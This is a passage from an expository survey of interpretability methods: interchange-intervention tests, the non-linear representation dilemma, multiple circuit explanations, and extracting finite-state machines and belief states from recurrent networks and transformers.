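The network appears to compare the pairs in the first layer and to have finished by the third. Most of this result depends on allowing rotations, because searching over groups of individual neurons gave at most 0.60 for the first program. With a RevNet, Sutter and colleagues got nearly perfect scores for the first two programs in all three layers, so the scores no longer indicated where the computation happened. They also got more than 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

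"Identity of first argument" stayed near 50% even with the RevNet, which seems to contradict the theorem. Their preferred explanation is that the RevNet was too small. When they trained it on 1,280,000 interventions, it couldn't get above 55% even on those. When they trained it on only 1,000, it got more than 99% of them right, presumably by memorising them. The near-collisions probably made the problem harder, because the map had to distinguish first shapes that the network represented almost identically. So the program failed because of an arbitrary limit on the map's size, and might have passed with a larger RevNet.

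The second task was indirect object identification. Given "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", a language model should continue with "Anna". The candidate program has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and the program answers with the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. With RevNet maps, IIA was nearly perfect on randomly initialised models of every size from 31 to 410 million parameters. The maps also aligned the program with the fully trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task, though with somewhat lower scores.

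These models violate the assumption that the network solves the task, but that assumption matters only when no hidden states are swapped, and nearly every test swaps some. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) above the network's own accuracy therefore suggests that the answers are coming from the mapping.

Their most direct test used networks whose programs they knew. The task was to compute (a AND b) OR (b AND c), where each letter is true when a particular pair of vectors matches. By the distributive law, this equals b AND (a OR c), so there are two correct programs with different intermediate variables. They trained one network to store the first program's intermediate variables in its second layer, and another to store the second program's.

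| Network trained on | Map | IIA of its own program | IIA of the other program |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a AND b) OR (b AND c) | Linear | about 1.00 | about 0.75 |
| b AND (a OR c) | Linear | about 1.00 | about 0.65 |
| Either | RevNet | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |

The test picked the right program both times with linear maps, a gain of one bit, but the gain was practically zero with RevNet maps. The networks and programs were the same in both cases, so the entire gain came from restricting the map.

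### Putnam's rock

Philosophers raised a version of this problem decades earlier. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect the theorem to arguments by Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) that nearly any physical system carries out any computation, if "carries out" is defined loosely enough. Putnam's argument concerns automata whose whole state is a single label. Suppose a rock passes through the physical states s₁, s₂ and s₃ in three successive seconds, and an automaton goes through A, B and A. If one again uses a lookup table, mapping s₁ and s₃ to A and s₂ to B, the rock has run the automaton.

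David Chalmers replied in *Does a rock implement every finite-state automaton?* (1996) that the state of a computation has several components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do, including in situations that never occur. The rock fails because the mapping doesn't specify what would have happened if one component had been different. Interchange interventions roughly test whether a mapping meets Chalmers's requirement.

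The theorem shows that this reply isn't enough unless one also restricts what counts as a part. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a circuit for the four-shapes task that stores only two values: D₁, whether the first pair matches, and D₂, the final answer, which it copies to the output. The circuit has no component for the second pair, but one can define B₂ as "D₁ equals D₂", which is true exactly when the second pair matches. Described in terms of D₁ and B₂, the circuit seems to run the ordinary program, which checks each pair and then compares the results. But to change D₁ while keeping B₂ fixed, a researcher has to change D₂ as well. The output then changes as the program predicts, even though D₁ has no influence on the output in the original circuit.

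They accept that the circuit implements the program, and even that every network implements every program, because the mapping does give real control over the system. But they argue that such a statement can be true without explaining anything. People usually want to know what the system will do with new inputs or after more training, rather than to understand one fixed list of inputs and outputs, and a contrived mapping is unlikely to tell them.

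### Does the map generalise?

The construction in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge. It requires complete knowledge of the network and of every input, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a map learned from some inputs will work on others. In one experiment, they used different names in training and testing. Even a RevNet then failed to align the program with the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter Pythia model. It still got a perfect score on the trained model, where a linear map also did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the model that had learned the task from the untrained one.

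Requiring a map to generalise rules out maps that memorise, but it is less effective against maps that have learned the task themselves. In hierarchical equality, the test vectors were new random numbers, and the maps still got over 80% on random networks. A map could do this by learning to compare vectors, but not by memorising a lookup table. A more demanding test would apply a map, without retraining, to a different kind of input. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite work by Huang and others (2025) in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how a model would behave on variants of a task.

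### Charging for complexity

Another response is to allow any map but count its complexity against the explanation. One would then choose the program and map that minimise

length of program + length of map + length of the list of errors

with all three in bits. The rotation for the AND network costs one angle, however many inputs there are. The map for the rival program needs an entry for every mixed code, and with n inputs and one variable there are n(n − 1) of those, or 999,000 for a thousand inputs. Unless the entries follow some simple rule, the rival quickly becomes very expensive.

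The Pythia results suggest that such a penalty on the mapping's complexity would reflect a real change in the model during training. At the start, aligning the 410-million-parameter model with the program required a RevNet with several layers. Later, one or two layers were enough, and by the end a linear map came close. The linear map's score roughly followed the model's own performance, which began to improve around step 3,000, while the eight-layer RevNet scored nearly 100% throughout.

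It is hard to decide how much to penalise a map for its complexity. A RevNet's length in bits depends on how one encodes it, and nobody has shown how many extra bits a gain of one percentage point in IIA would justify. Researchers argued about the same problem with probes for years. Some checked how much a probe could memorise, and others plotted accuracy against complexity or measured description length, but Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never settled. Researchers must therefore either restrict the map without justification or accept an uninformative test, which Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma.

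### Is linearity justified?

One could also defend the restriction to linear maps with evidence. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies that found linear variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and other tasks, and in 2025 they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stored non-linearly. There are exceptions in smaller networks, such as recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, which can store a symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length. No rotation can separate the two. Sutter and colleagues also count days of the week arranged on a circle and numbers on a helix as evidence against linearity, but Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the known cases in language models as linear features with several dimensions. *How are linear representations learned? (2026)* reports that concepts in trained networks often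 behave approximately like directions but seldom perfectly.

Much of this evidence is somewhat circular because most of the studies searched only for linear variables. They show that such variables are common, but they provide less evidence about what a wider search would have found.

Linear maps can also match a network to an algorithm it doesn't implement. The original DAS paper tested rotations on random networks. They failed on small networks, but IIA rose above chance once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes how this can happen in trained models too. Suppose a language model has one direction that determines whether the next verb is singular (−1) or plural (+1), and an unrelated neuron that is −2 for masculine subjects and +2 for feminine ones. The rest of the model never uses that neuron. All the subjects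 are singular, so the hidden states are (−2, −1) for "the man" and (2, −1) for "the woman". A 45-degree rotation makes one new dimension the sum of the two numbers and the other their difference, both divided by √2. Copying the sum from "the woman" into "the man" and rotating back gives (0, 1), so the verb becomes plural. The opposite swap gives (0, −3), which is singular. The results look as if the subject's gender determined the verb's number, which it doesn't.

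An invertible linear map can provably do this whenever one direction separates the inputs, another steers the output, and the inputs within each group lie close enough together along the first direction. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations. A rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two dimensions produced the gender example in a real model, Pythia-1B.

A more worrying case involves a hypothesis from earlier work, that language models store a carry when they add, as people do when they add 27 and 64. Rotations did not reveal a carry in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly larger class of maps did. To check whether the model used it, Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions identified with the map. Accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. Models can sometimes compensate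 for a deleted part, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model adds without the supposed carry.

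## Counting surviving explanations in networks small enough to search

The theorem on unrestricted maps doesn't apply if each program variable has to occupy particular neurons. To see how many explanations survive that restriction, Méloux and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons so small that a computer could check every candidate. Each network received two bits and learned a logic gate, such as AND, OR or XOR. The standard version had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

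### Four searches

They compared two strategies. The circuit-first strategy looks for a place in the network before looking for an algorithm:

1. Find the circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's neurons and connections. Delete everything else, and keep the circuit if it still gives the right answer for every input.
2. Interpret each circuit. Give every neuron in it a logic gate and a threshold, and keep the interpretation if it is consistent with the activations.

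The algorithm-first strategy works in the opposite order:

3. List the algorithms. Write down every logical formula, up to a fixed depth, that computes the target gate.
4. Map each algorithm onto the network. Assign the formula's intermediate steps to neurons, and keep the mapping if it passes a test with interchange interventions.

In the second search, activations above a neuron's threshold count as 1 and those below it count as 0. An interpretation is consistent if, for every input, each neuron's bit equals the output of its assigned gate on the neuron's input bits. For example, if a first-layer neuron is interpreted as NAND, which returns 1 unless both inputs are 1, its activation must be below the threshold on (1, 1) and above it on the other three inputs.

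The choice of threshold can change which gate a neuron computes. In one XOR network, a neuron's activation was highest on (0, 0), lower on (0, 1) and (1, 0), and lowest on (1, 1). With a threshold of −0.003 it computes NAND, and with a threshold of 0.321 it computes NOR, which is true only if both inputs are 0.

### How many explanations survived

In their first XOR example, 85 circuits got every input right. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, or about 45,500 in total. They tried only two formulas in the algorithm-first search, and both survived. The two formulas had a combined 159 perfect mappings that were minimal, meaning no neuron could be left out.

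As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Training a network on several gates at once, up to four, reduced the counts, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons. Longer training modestly reduced the number of surviving algorithms but otherwise made little difference. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations for untrained networks that computed a gate by chance. In a case based on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they found 3,209 valid circuits.

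### Different places or different algorithms

Many of these explanations describe the same algorithm in different places. If a circuit works with or without each of ten connections, those connections alone produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 circuits, which may all implement the same algorithm. To measure how much the hidden states narrow down the algorithm, it is better to count the surviving formulas instead.

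There are 56 formulas for XOR up to depth 3, if one ignores the order of inputs to a gate. Méloux and colleagues list the survivors for one network, in which they had also found 59 circuits and 114,230 interpretations. Only four formulas survived:

| Formula | Mappings |
|---|---|
| NAND(A, B) and OR(A, B) | 2 |
| not [AND(A, B) or NOR(A, B)] | 2 |
| not [AND(A, B) or NOR(A, B)], and OR(A, B) | 4 |
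| not [AND(A, B) or NOR(A, B) or NOR(A, B)] | 4 |

The hidden states therefore excluded 52 of the 56 formulas, a gain of log₂(56/4), or about 3.8 bits. Some of the remaining ambiguity is about which neurons the formulas use. For example, the first formula can use either of two neurons in the first hidden layer, because both represent OR equally well.

Four is arguably still too many. The second formula is the first with both intermediate values negated. The third computes XOR and then checks again that at least one input is 1, which doesn't affect the output. The fourth is a negated version of the third. Merging such variants would also shorten the original list of 56, so the gain in bits might not change much.

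The first and third formulas also predict different results for some interventions. Suppose the network runs on (0, 0) while the neuron that represents OR takes its value from (0, 1). The first formula gives 1, but the third gives 0 because its separate NOR step is still true. The network can return only one of these answers. The second and fourth formulas conflict in the same way, so at most two of the four can survive if every swap of a single variable has to succeed.

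The circuit-first search yields many interpretations for a different reason. One of the 59 circuits has two neurons in each hidden layer and 24 interpretations. In all 24, the first hidden layer computes NAND and NOR. The 24 interpretations come from six choices of thresholds, each with four ways of naming the gates. Under one choice of thresholds, for instance, the output gate can be "not p" or "q and not p", where p and q are the bits in the second hidden layer. These differ only when p and q are both 0, which no input produces, so only an intervention could distinguish them.

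In Méloux and colleagues' standard setup, an average of 2.7 algorithms and about 107,000 circuit interpretations survived per network. When they added noise to the training inputs, the average number of interpretations rose to about 285,000, but the number of algorithms did not change significantly (2.56). The number of interpretations is therefore a poor measure of how uncertain the algorithm is.

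### A case where the algorithm is ambiguous

These results depend on assigning variables to whole neurons. *Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about the study, shows what can happen if variables may be combinations of neurons. In its XOR network, the three hidden neurons are

h₁ = x, h₂ = y, h₃ = x AND y

and the output is 1 when h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is greater than 1/2. One can define two variables

a₁ = h₁ − h₃, a₂ = h₂ − h₃

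which mean "x and not y" and "y and not x". The output is then a₁ OR a₂. But one can equally well define

b₁ = 1 − h₃, b₂ = h₁ + h₂ − h₃

which are NAND and OR, and the output is then b₁ AND b₂.

These are the cases program and the OR/AND program from the earlier XOR example, and this time both fit. Interchange interventions don't distinguish them either. The output is 1 exactly when a₁ + a₂ is greater than 1/2, and also exactly when b₁ + b₂ is greater than 3/2, so each program correctly predicts the result of every swap of its own variables. Requiring one neuron per variable would exclude both programs, since no single neuron represents "x and not y" or "x or y".

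### Circuits in language models

Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, but one can search for several that work. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for indirect object identification in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They looked for a small set of connections that could do the task with all others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the total, and shared only 96. With either set alone, the model got every test sentence right. Deleting either set from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly the result of guessing between the two names.

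Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms for the task. But they compared connections, and two sets with different connections could still carry out the same steps. They also note that they define a circuit differently from Méloux and colleagues, so neither result directly replicates the other.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different circuits compute different things. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence, such as producing D after "A B C D … A B C", using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared across most frequency groups recovered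 at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between common and rare tokens also worked.

A negative result like this could mean that the tests were too weak. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to use a memorised table after another. Deleting components directly showed that the two rules relied on different ones, and the same tests then detected the difference. This is fairly convincing evidence that the Pythia circuits differed mainly in location, at least at the level of whole components. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared how its own circuits functioned and found that they were not interchangeable.

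### Proposed remedies

There is only weak evidence that preferring the smallest explanation, or training networks with fewer active parts, narrows down the surviving explanations. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* describes small networks trained on logic tasks with L1 regularisation, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. The penalty correlated only weakly with uniqueness, while wider hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits. In GPT-2, Chen and colleagues reduced the explanation of indirect object identification to three connections, and could still find good alternatives after removing any one of them.

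Preferring the simplest mapping also doesn't help choose between symmetric mappings. If two neurons represent OR equally well, the mapping that uses one is exactly as simple as the mapping that uses the other.

Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria based on causal abstraction, which could mean requiring an explanation to account for every hidden state. An explanation of a circuit normally ignores the neurons outside it, even if they affect the answer. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, part of a series of posts that reproduced the ambiguity in a tiny XOR network, tests a version of this idea. Two circuits had tied on tests of whether they were sufficient and necessary for the right answer. The post then tested whether the rest of the network could restore the right answer when the circuit had activations from a different input, and whether the network still gave the right answer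 when the rest had those activations instead. One set of neurons did best on both tests, but several circuits with those same neurons and different connections still had identical scores.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the remedy depends on the source of the ambiguity. If many explanations fit because the class of allowed explanations is too flexible, researchers should restrict the class. If the network contains several pathways that can each produce the answer, they need more varied interventions. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics appeared to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. By analogy, researchers should run their method on randomised networks to see whether it finds an explanation there too. If several explanations survive these steps, they should report all of them, not just the one their software returned.

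These remedies work on different parts of the problem. Restricting the map to single neurons excludes both programs in the *Paper Spotlight* network, but if a network has two identical OR neurons, the map can still use either one. Testing more interventions can distinguish "not p" from "q and not p", but not two programs that correctly predict the result of every permitted intervention.

### Does uniqueness matter?

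Méloux and colleagues accept that having several incompatible explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. They think it does matter if the explanation is supposed to provide understanding, because it is then unclear what one has understood. They also allow that there may be a fundamental limit, as in sciences where several valid theories coexist.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) criticises the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts, regardless of the explanation's purpose. For example, sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features, find more or fewer features depending on the researcher's settings, and there is no principled way to decide which number is right. The paper favours explanatory pluralism, the view that different purposes may require different and overlapping models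 of the same system.

An explanation can be wrong even if different purposes call for different explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, which explanations they allow and how they measure error. Once they have fixed these, the network determines which explanations do best. Asking fewer questions doesn't rule out any explanation that answered all the original ones perfectly, because it will also answer those that remain. Someone who believes that the network runs one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out.

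A person who wants to read the synthesized program can usually tolerate not knowing which of two neurons holds the OR, but a person who wants to edit the network can't, because changing one copy may leave the other in use. Ambiguity about the algorithm matters to both, but its extent depends on which differences one counts. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, study the related question of when two models share an interpretation. Without a rule for which differences count, one can't say whether the XOR network above has four surviving algorithms, two or one.

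## Do hidden states encode discrete variables?

Méloux and colleagues turned each neuron of their tiny networks into a bit by choosing a threshold. Most attempts to extract a program from a recurrent network do something similar with the hidden state as a whole. They sort the recorded vectors into groups and treat each group as one state of a finite-state machine. The resulting machine describes the network correctly if three conditions hold:

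- The hidden states form a finite number of clusters.
- Each cluster is one state of the program.
- All members of a cluster behave alike on every continuation. If the network starts from any two of them and reads the same further symbols, it gives the same outputs, however many symbols it reads.

Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) call this the clustering hypothesis in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*. The last condition is the hardest to check, because there are infinitely many continuations. It also determines whether a cluster is a state, because in automata theory two states are equivalent exactly when they give the same outputs on every continuation.

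### From vectors to a transition table

Giles, Miller and colleagues extracted machines from recurrent networks in the early 1990s, assuming only that a finite-state machine could represent the rules the network had learned. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Run the network on many strings, record the hidden state after every symbol, and group the recorded states.
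2. For each group and each symbol, note which group comes next. This gives a transition table.
3. Minimise the machine by merging any groups that behave alike on every continuation.

The early method for the first step was a grid, which divides each neuron's range into bins. With two bins and a threshold of 0.5, the hidden state (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) becomes (1, 0, 0). The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and 30 neurons with two bins each give more than a billion cells. Later researchers mostly used clustering algorithms such as k-means, which places k centres among the hidden states and assigns each state to the nearest centre.

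As an example, take a network that reads bits and outputs 1 whenever the number of ones so far is odd. Suppose it has two hidden neurons, and its recorded states occupy three cells of the grid:

| Cell | Typical hidden state | Output | Next cell after 0 | Next cell after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 (start) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0 | 01 | 10 |
| 10 | (0.8, 0.2) | 1 | 11 | 01 |
| 11 | (0.9, 0.7) | 1 | 11 | 01 |

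Cells 10 and 11 have the same output and the same successors, so minimisation merges them. The resulting two-state machine tracks parity (whether the count is odd or even). It is easier to read, but it leaves out that when the count is odd, the network's hidden state also shows whether the last symbol was a 0.

In real recordings, a cluster may mix two program states, and the same symbol will then lead from it sometimes to one cluster and sometimes to another. Wang and colleagues keep the most frequent transition and discard the rest. Their procedure therefore returns a deterministic machine whether or not the clustering hypothesis is true, so getting one is no evidence for the hypothesis.

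### Kolen's objections

In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen argued that this kind of extraction can produce illusory machines. One reason is sensitivity to initial conditions, where tiny differences between hidden states grow exponentially. Kolen demonstrated this with a network that has three hidden neurons and no input, and that outputs A if the first neuron is negative and B otherwise. Kolen started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01, which any reasonable clustering would have put in one group. At the seventh step, some gave A and others B. By the fiftieth, they had spread over the whole region that the network visits.

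A simpler system from the same paper can be worked by hand. The state is a number x between 0 and 1, and each step doubles it and drops the whole-number part. The output is A if x is in the lowest third, B in the middle third and C in the highest. Here are two nearby starting points:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.10 (A) | 0.20 (A) | 0.40 (B) | 0.80 (C) | 0.60 (B) | 0.20 (A) |
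| Second run | 0.11 (A) | 0.22 (A) | 0.44 (B) | 0.88 (C) | 0.76 (C) | 0.52 (B) |

If we treat the three thirds as program states, A can lead to A or B, B to C or A, and C to B or C, so the system looks random although every step is deterministic. Smaller cells don't solve the problem. If each cell is a millionth wide, the gap between its two ends grows to more than a third within 19 doublings, and by then the outputs must have differed. No two values of x produce the same future outputs, so no finite-state machine describes the system exactly.

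Kolen defined the demonstration network by an equation rather than training it on a task, so it shows that extraction can fail but not how often. A network that classifies very long strings correctly can't let small differences grow until they change its answers. But Blair and Pollack (1995) point out in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* that trained networks can also learn languages that no finite-state machine recognises.

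The other objection is that the kind of grammar needed to describe a system can depend on how the system is measured. Suppose a point moves around a circle by 55 degrees between observations, and an observer writes r when it is in the right half and l when it is in the left. The record might begin rrrr lll rrr llll rrr lll. At slower speeds the runs are longer, but each run of l's still differs in length from the preceding run of r's by at most one. A machine that recognised such records at every speed would have to count arbitrarily many r's. No finite-state machine can do this, so the records need a context-free grammar, the next level in the standard hierarchy of formal languages. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, records of the same motion need a context-sensitive grammar, which is one level higher still.

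This argument matters less to someone studying a single network, because Kolen's languages combine the records of many points with different speeds. The point that moves by 55 degrees visits only 72 positions before it repeats, so a machine with 72 states describes it exactly. Kolen also accepted that the network's dynamics may not matter to an engineer who only wants a machine and will discard the network. They do matter if the machine is supposed to explain the network.

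### Clusters without training

Researchers had often reported that hidden states formed clusters after training, and some took this as a sign of what the network had learned. *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (Kolen, 1994) tested a network with two hidden neurons and random weights on strings from the Reber grammar, a small finite-state machine. The hidden states clustered by the last two symbols, which determine the machine's state in this grammar. The clusters therefore matched the machine's states even though the network had not been trained.

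The explanation is that each step of such a network usually shrinks the space of hidden states. Suppose the state is a number h between 0 and 1, and the update for an input bit x is

h′ = h/3 + 2x/3

After a 0, h lies between 0 and 1/3, and after a 1 it lies between 2/3 and 1. The symbol before that decides which part of the interval h falls in. After two symbols there are four separate clusters:

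| Last two symbols | Range of h |
|---|---|
| 00 | 0 to 1/9 |
| 10 | 2/9 to 1/3 |
| 01 | 2/3 to 7/9 |
| 11 | 8/9 to 1 |

Kolen concluded that training mostly needs to adjust how the output layer maps the clusters to outputs. That is plausible for the Reber grammar but not for parity. The strings 11 and 111 both end in 11, so they fall in the same one of these four clusters, even though 11 has an even number of ones and 111 has an odd number. Tasks like parity are therefore a better test of whether training produced the clusters.

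### Tests against known machines

Wang and colleagues trained networks on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over 0 and 1 that includes a parity task. For each grammar, they trained ten networks and ran k-means with every k from 3 to 15, giving 130 extractions per grammar. On average, 75% of these produced a machine with a perfect score on the test strings. The worst grammar had a success rate of 50%, partly because the range of k started below the number of states needed.

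They presented this as an answer to Kolen, because the ten networks started from different random hidden states, which made little difference once k was large enough. But Kolen was asking a different question, about what happens to nearby hidden states within one trained network.

Some of the extracted machines performed better than the networks. On the grammar that forbids three zeros in a row, one network scored a perfect 1 on short strings but below 0.01 on strings of 200 symbols. The machine extracted from it scored 1 on the long strings. The machine is useful for recognising the language, but as an explanation of the network it is wrong about nearly all the long strings.

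Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, looked for clusters in the hidden states of newer kinds of recurrent network. They used t-SNE to plot 400 ten-dimensional hidden states from each network in two dimensions, and saw roughly ten clusters in most plots. This is weak evidence, because t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between clusters.

In a much larger test, Muškardin and colleagues trained 1,416 networks on 59 languages for which they knew the smallest machine, and kept the 1,350 that were at least 80% accurate. They ran each network and its machine on the same strings, and labelled every hidden state with the machine's state at the same point in the string.

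Linear classifiers were given these labels to test whether the true states were separable. The better classifier, logistic regression, identified every recorded state correctly in 1,235 networks, or 91%. A simple alignment map therefore usually exists, but finding it this way requires knowing the machine in advance.

They also ran clustering algorithms without the labels and checked whether each cluster contained only one true state. Their measure of a cluster's ambiguity is

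−Σ p(q) log p(q)

where p(q) is the share of the cluster's members with the true state q, and the base of the logarithm is the number of states in the machine. A cluster with a single true state scores 0, and an even mixture of all the states scores 1. A clustering is perfect if every cluster scores 0. In the table, n is the number of states in the true machine.

| Method | Average number of clusters | Networks with a perfect clustering (of 1,350) |
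|---|---|---|
| k-means, k = n | 8.5 | 49 |
| k-means, k = 2n | 16 | 209 |
| k-means, k = 4n | 33 | 432 |
| k-means, k = 8n | 67 | 783 |
| Mean shift, narrowest setting | 391 | 1,331 |

K-means almost always mixed some of the states when it had as many clusters as there were true states. The networks may still have had discrete states, since a network may use several clusters for one state. Muškardin and colleagues show how to build a network by hand that has a separate cluster for every combination of state and input symbol. The machines they extracted from perfect clusterings had superfluous states, which minimisation removed.

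The nearly perfect result for mean shift, an algorithm that looks for dense regions, is much less impressive than it looks. Muškardin and colleagues ran it on about 2,500 hidden states per network, and the average cluster had only six or seven members. If every hidden state had its own cluster, the ambiguity would always be zero, but the clustering would again be a lookup table. They acknowledge that such clusterings hardly group anything.

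The result for k = 8n is more informative. The clustering was perfect in 58% of the networks, and ambiguity averaged only 0.018 but reached 0.67 in the worst case. Gated recurrent units, which learn how much of their old state to keep, formed the clearest clusters, and simple networks with ReLU formed the least clear ones. In the training runs that Muškardin and colleagues tracked, ambiguity fell as accuracy rose, with correlations between −0.87 and −0.96. We would not expect this if shrinking alone caused the clusters, so training apparently contributes to them.

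However, the labels come from the true machine, not from the network's future behaviour. If a network is 80% accurate, two hidden states with the same label may still lead it to different answers. A perfect clustering therefore supports the third condition only as far as the network agrees with the machine. The strings in these tests also had at most 15 symbols.

### Making a network run on discrete states

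Another way to test whether hidden states encode discrete variables is to force the network to pass only discrete information from one step to the next. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) did this by training an autoencoder (a network that compresses a vector and then reconstructs it) on recorded hidden states and inserting it into the recurrent loop. The compressed vector could contain only the values −1, 0 and 1. If the network still works, it can't have depended on anything the compression removed. Michaud and colleagues use integer and Boolean autoencoders.

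On the Tomita parity task, a compressed state with 16 entries preserved perfect accuracy. The network visited 316 discrete states, which minimisation reduced to the correct four. With eight entries, accuracy fell to 96% and minimisation left 115 states, so losing a little information can make the program too large to read.

They also tried networks that played Atari video games, and discretised both the networks' observations and their hidden states. A network that played Pong perfectly needed only three states after minimisation, one for each action. Each observation led to the same state whatever the previous state had been, so the network didn't need its memory. A network that played Bowling ignored the screen and repeated a fixed sequence of moves, which would have been hard to notice by watching the game.

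Breakout was harder. The original network scored 773, but with the autoencoders inserted it scored between 25 and 85. Further training to imitate the original raised this to at most 423. One problem was that the discretised network never pressed the button needed to continue after clearing the first board, because the autoencoders reconstructed this rare situation badly. The extra training also changed the network, so the final machine, which had as few as eight states, describes the modified network rather than the original.

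### How discrete states can form during training

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied how training can produce discrete states in the first place. They trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden neurons on the parity of every bit string up to length 10. At first it gave each string its own hidden state, like a tree that branches at every symbol. Then many of these states merged until only finitely many were left, and the network began to classify strings of any length correctly. They tested it on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

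All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged required the same outputs on every continuation. This is the third condition of the clustering hypothesis, and recency can't explain it in a parity task. Van Rossem and Saxe's explanation is that nearby hidden states produce similar outputs. If two strings need the same outputs from then on, and the network is already right about one of them, moving the other's hidden state closer reduces the error. Their simplified model predicts that such a pair merges only if

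C < N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

Here C is a constant that depends on the network, N is the number of possible continuations in the training data, and G, which is less than 1, measures the size of the initial weights. m is the length of the shorter string, and n is the length of the shortest continuation. Mergers therefore need enough data, small initial weights and fairly long strings. Otherwise, the network can fit its training data perfectly while keeping a separate state for every string, in which case the extracted program would be little more than a list of the training examples.

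Even the successful network kept many more states than the two it needed, because some equivalent states never came close enough to merge. In a one-layer transformer trained on subtraction with remainders, van Rossem and Saxe found no clear merging in the hidden states but did find it in the attention weights.

### Continuous beliefs in transformers

Some tasks call for a continuous state. A hidden Markov model is a finite-state machine that moves at random and emits symbols, and an observer sees only the symbols. The best predictor has to track the probability of each state, and these probabilities are called the belief state. Suppose a model has two states, switches between them with probability 0.1 at each step, and emits "a" with probability 0.8 in the first state and 0.2 in the second. If both states are equally likely at the start, the probability of being in the first state is 0.74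 after one "a" and the switch that may follow, 0.84 after two and 0.86 after three. Other sequences give other values. A program can store this probability and update it with a line of arithmetic, while a finite-state machine can only approximate it and needs more states to be more accurate.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for such beliefs in six open language models. They prompted the models with sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the belief states from the activations with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect reconstruction. Replacing a model's belief with a different one moved its predictions towards those the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not.

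These scores probably overstate how closely the models track beliefs. Even when each letter depended on at most the previous letter, the probe scores were surprisingly high for three of the four families of Markov models. As in Kolen's random network, traces of recent symbols can look like a computed state. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a similar effect in a small transformer, where probes reconstructed beliefs with an R² of at least 0.83 before training and at least 0.998 afterwards. Balcells and colleagues found extra information where the theory predicted it. But a belief also determines the probabilities of the next letter, so the interventions may have worked by changing only those probabilities.

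Clustering can produce groups even when the underlying state is continuous. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), a transformer trained on a three-state Markov model has hidden states that form a fractal, a shape with structure at every scale. There may be no natural number of clusters, because finer clustering keeps producing smaller groups. The activations between the transformer's attention and its MLP form a different fractal, so the clusters could also depend on which activations are used. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a case that is easier to mistake for a discrete one. The text's latent variable has eight states, and after enough words in one state, the ideal belief assigns that state almost all the probability. Activations recorded at those points might form eight neat clusters even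 if the model tracks intermediate probabilities at other points.

### Naming the clusters

Even perfect clusters don't determine a program's variables. Suppose a parity network has four clusters, one for each combination of the current parity p and the last symbol s. There are 24 ways to label four clusters with two bits. If we ignore swapping or negating the bits, three remain, and each gives a different program. Let q be the parity before the last symbol, and x the new symbol:

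| Stored variables | Update | Output |
|---|---|---|
| p and s | p becomes p xor x, s becomes x | p |
| p and q | q becomes p, p becomes p xor x | p |
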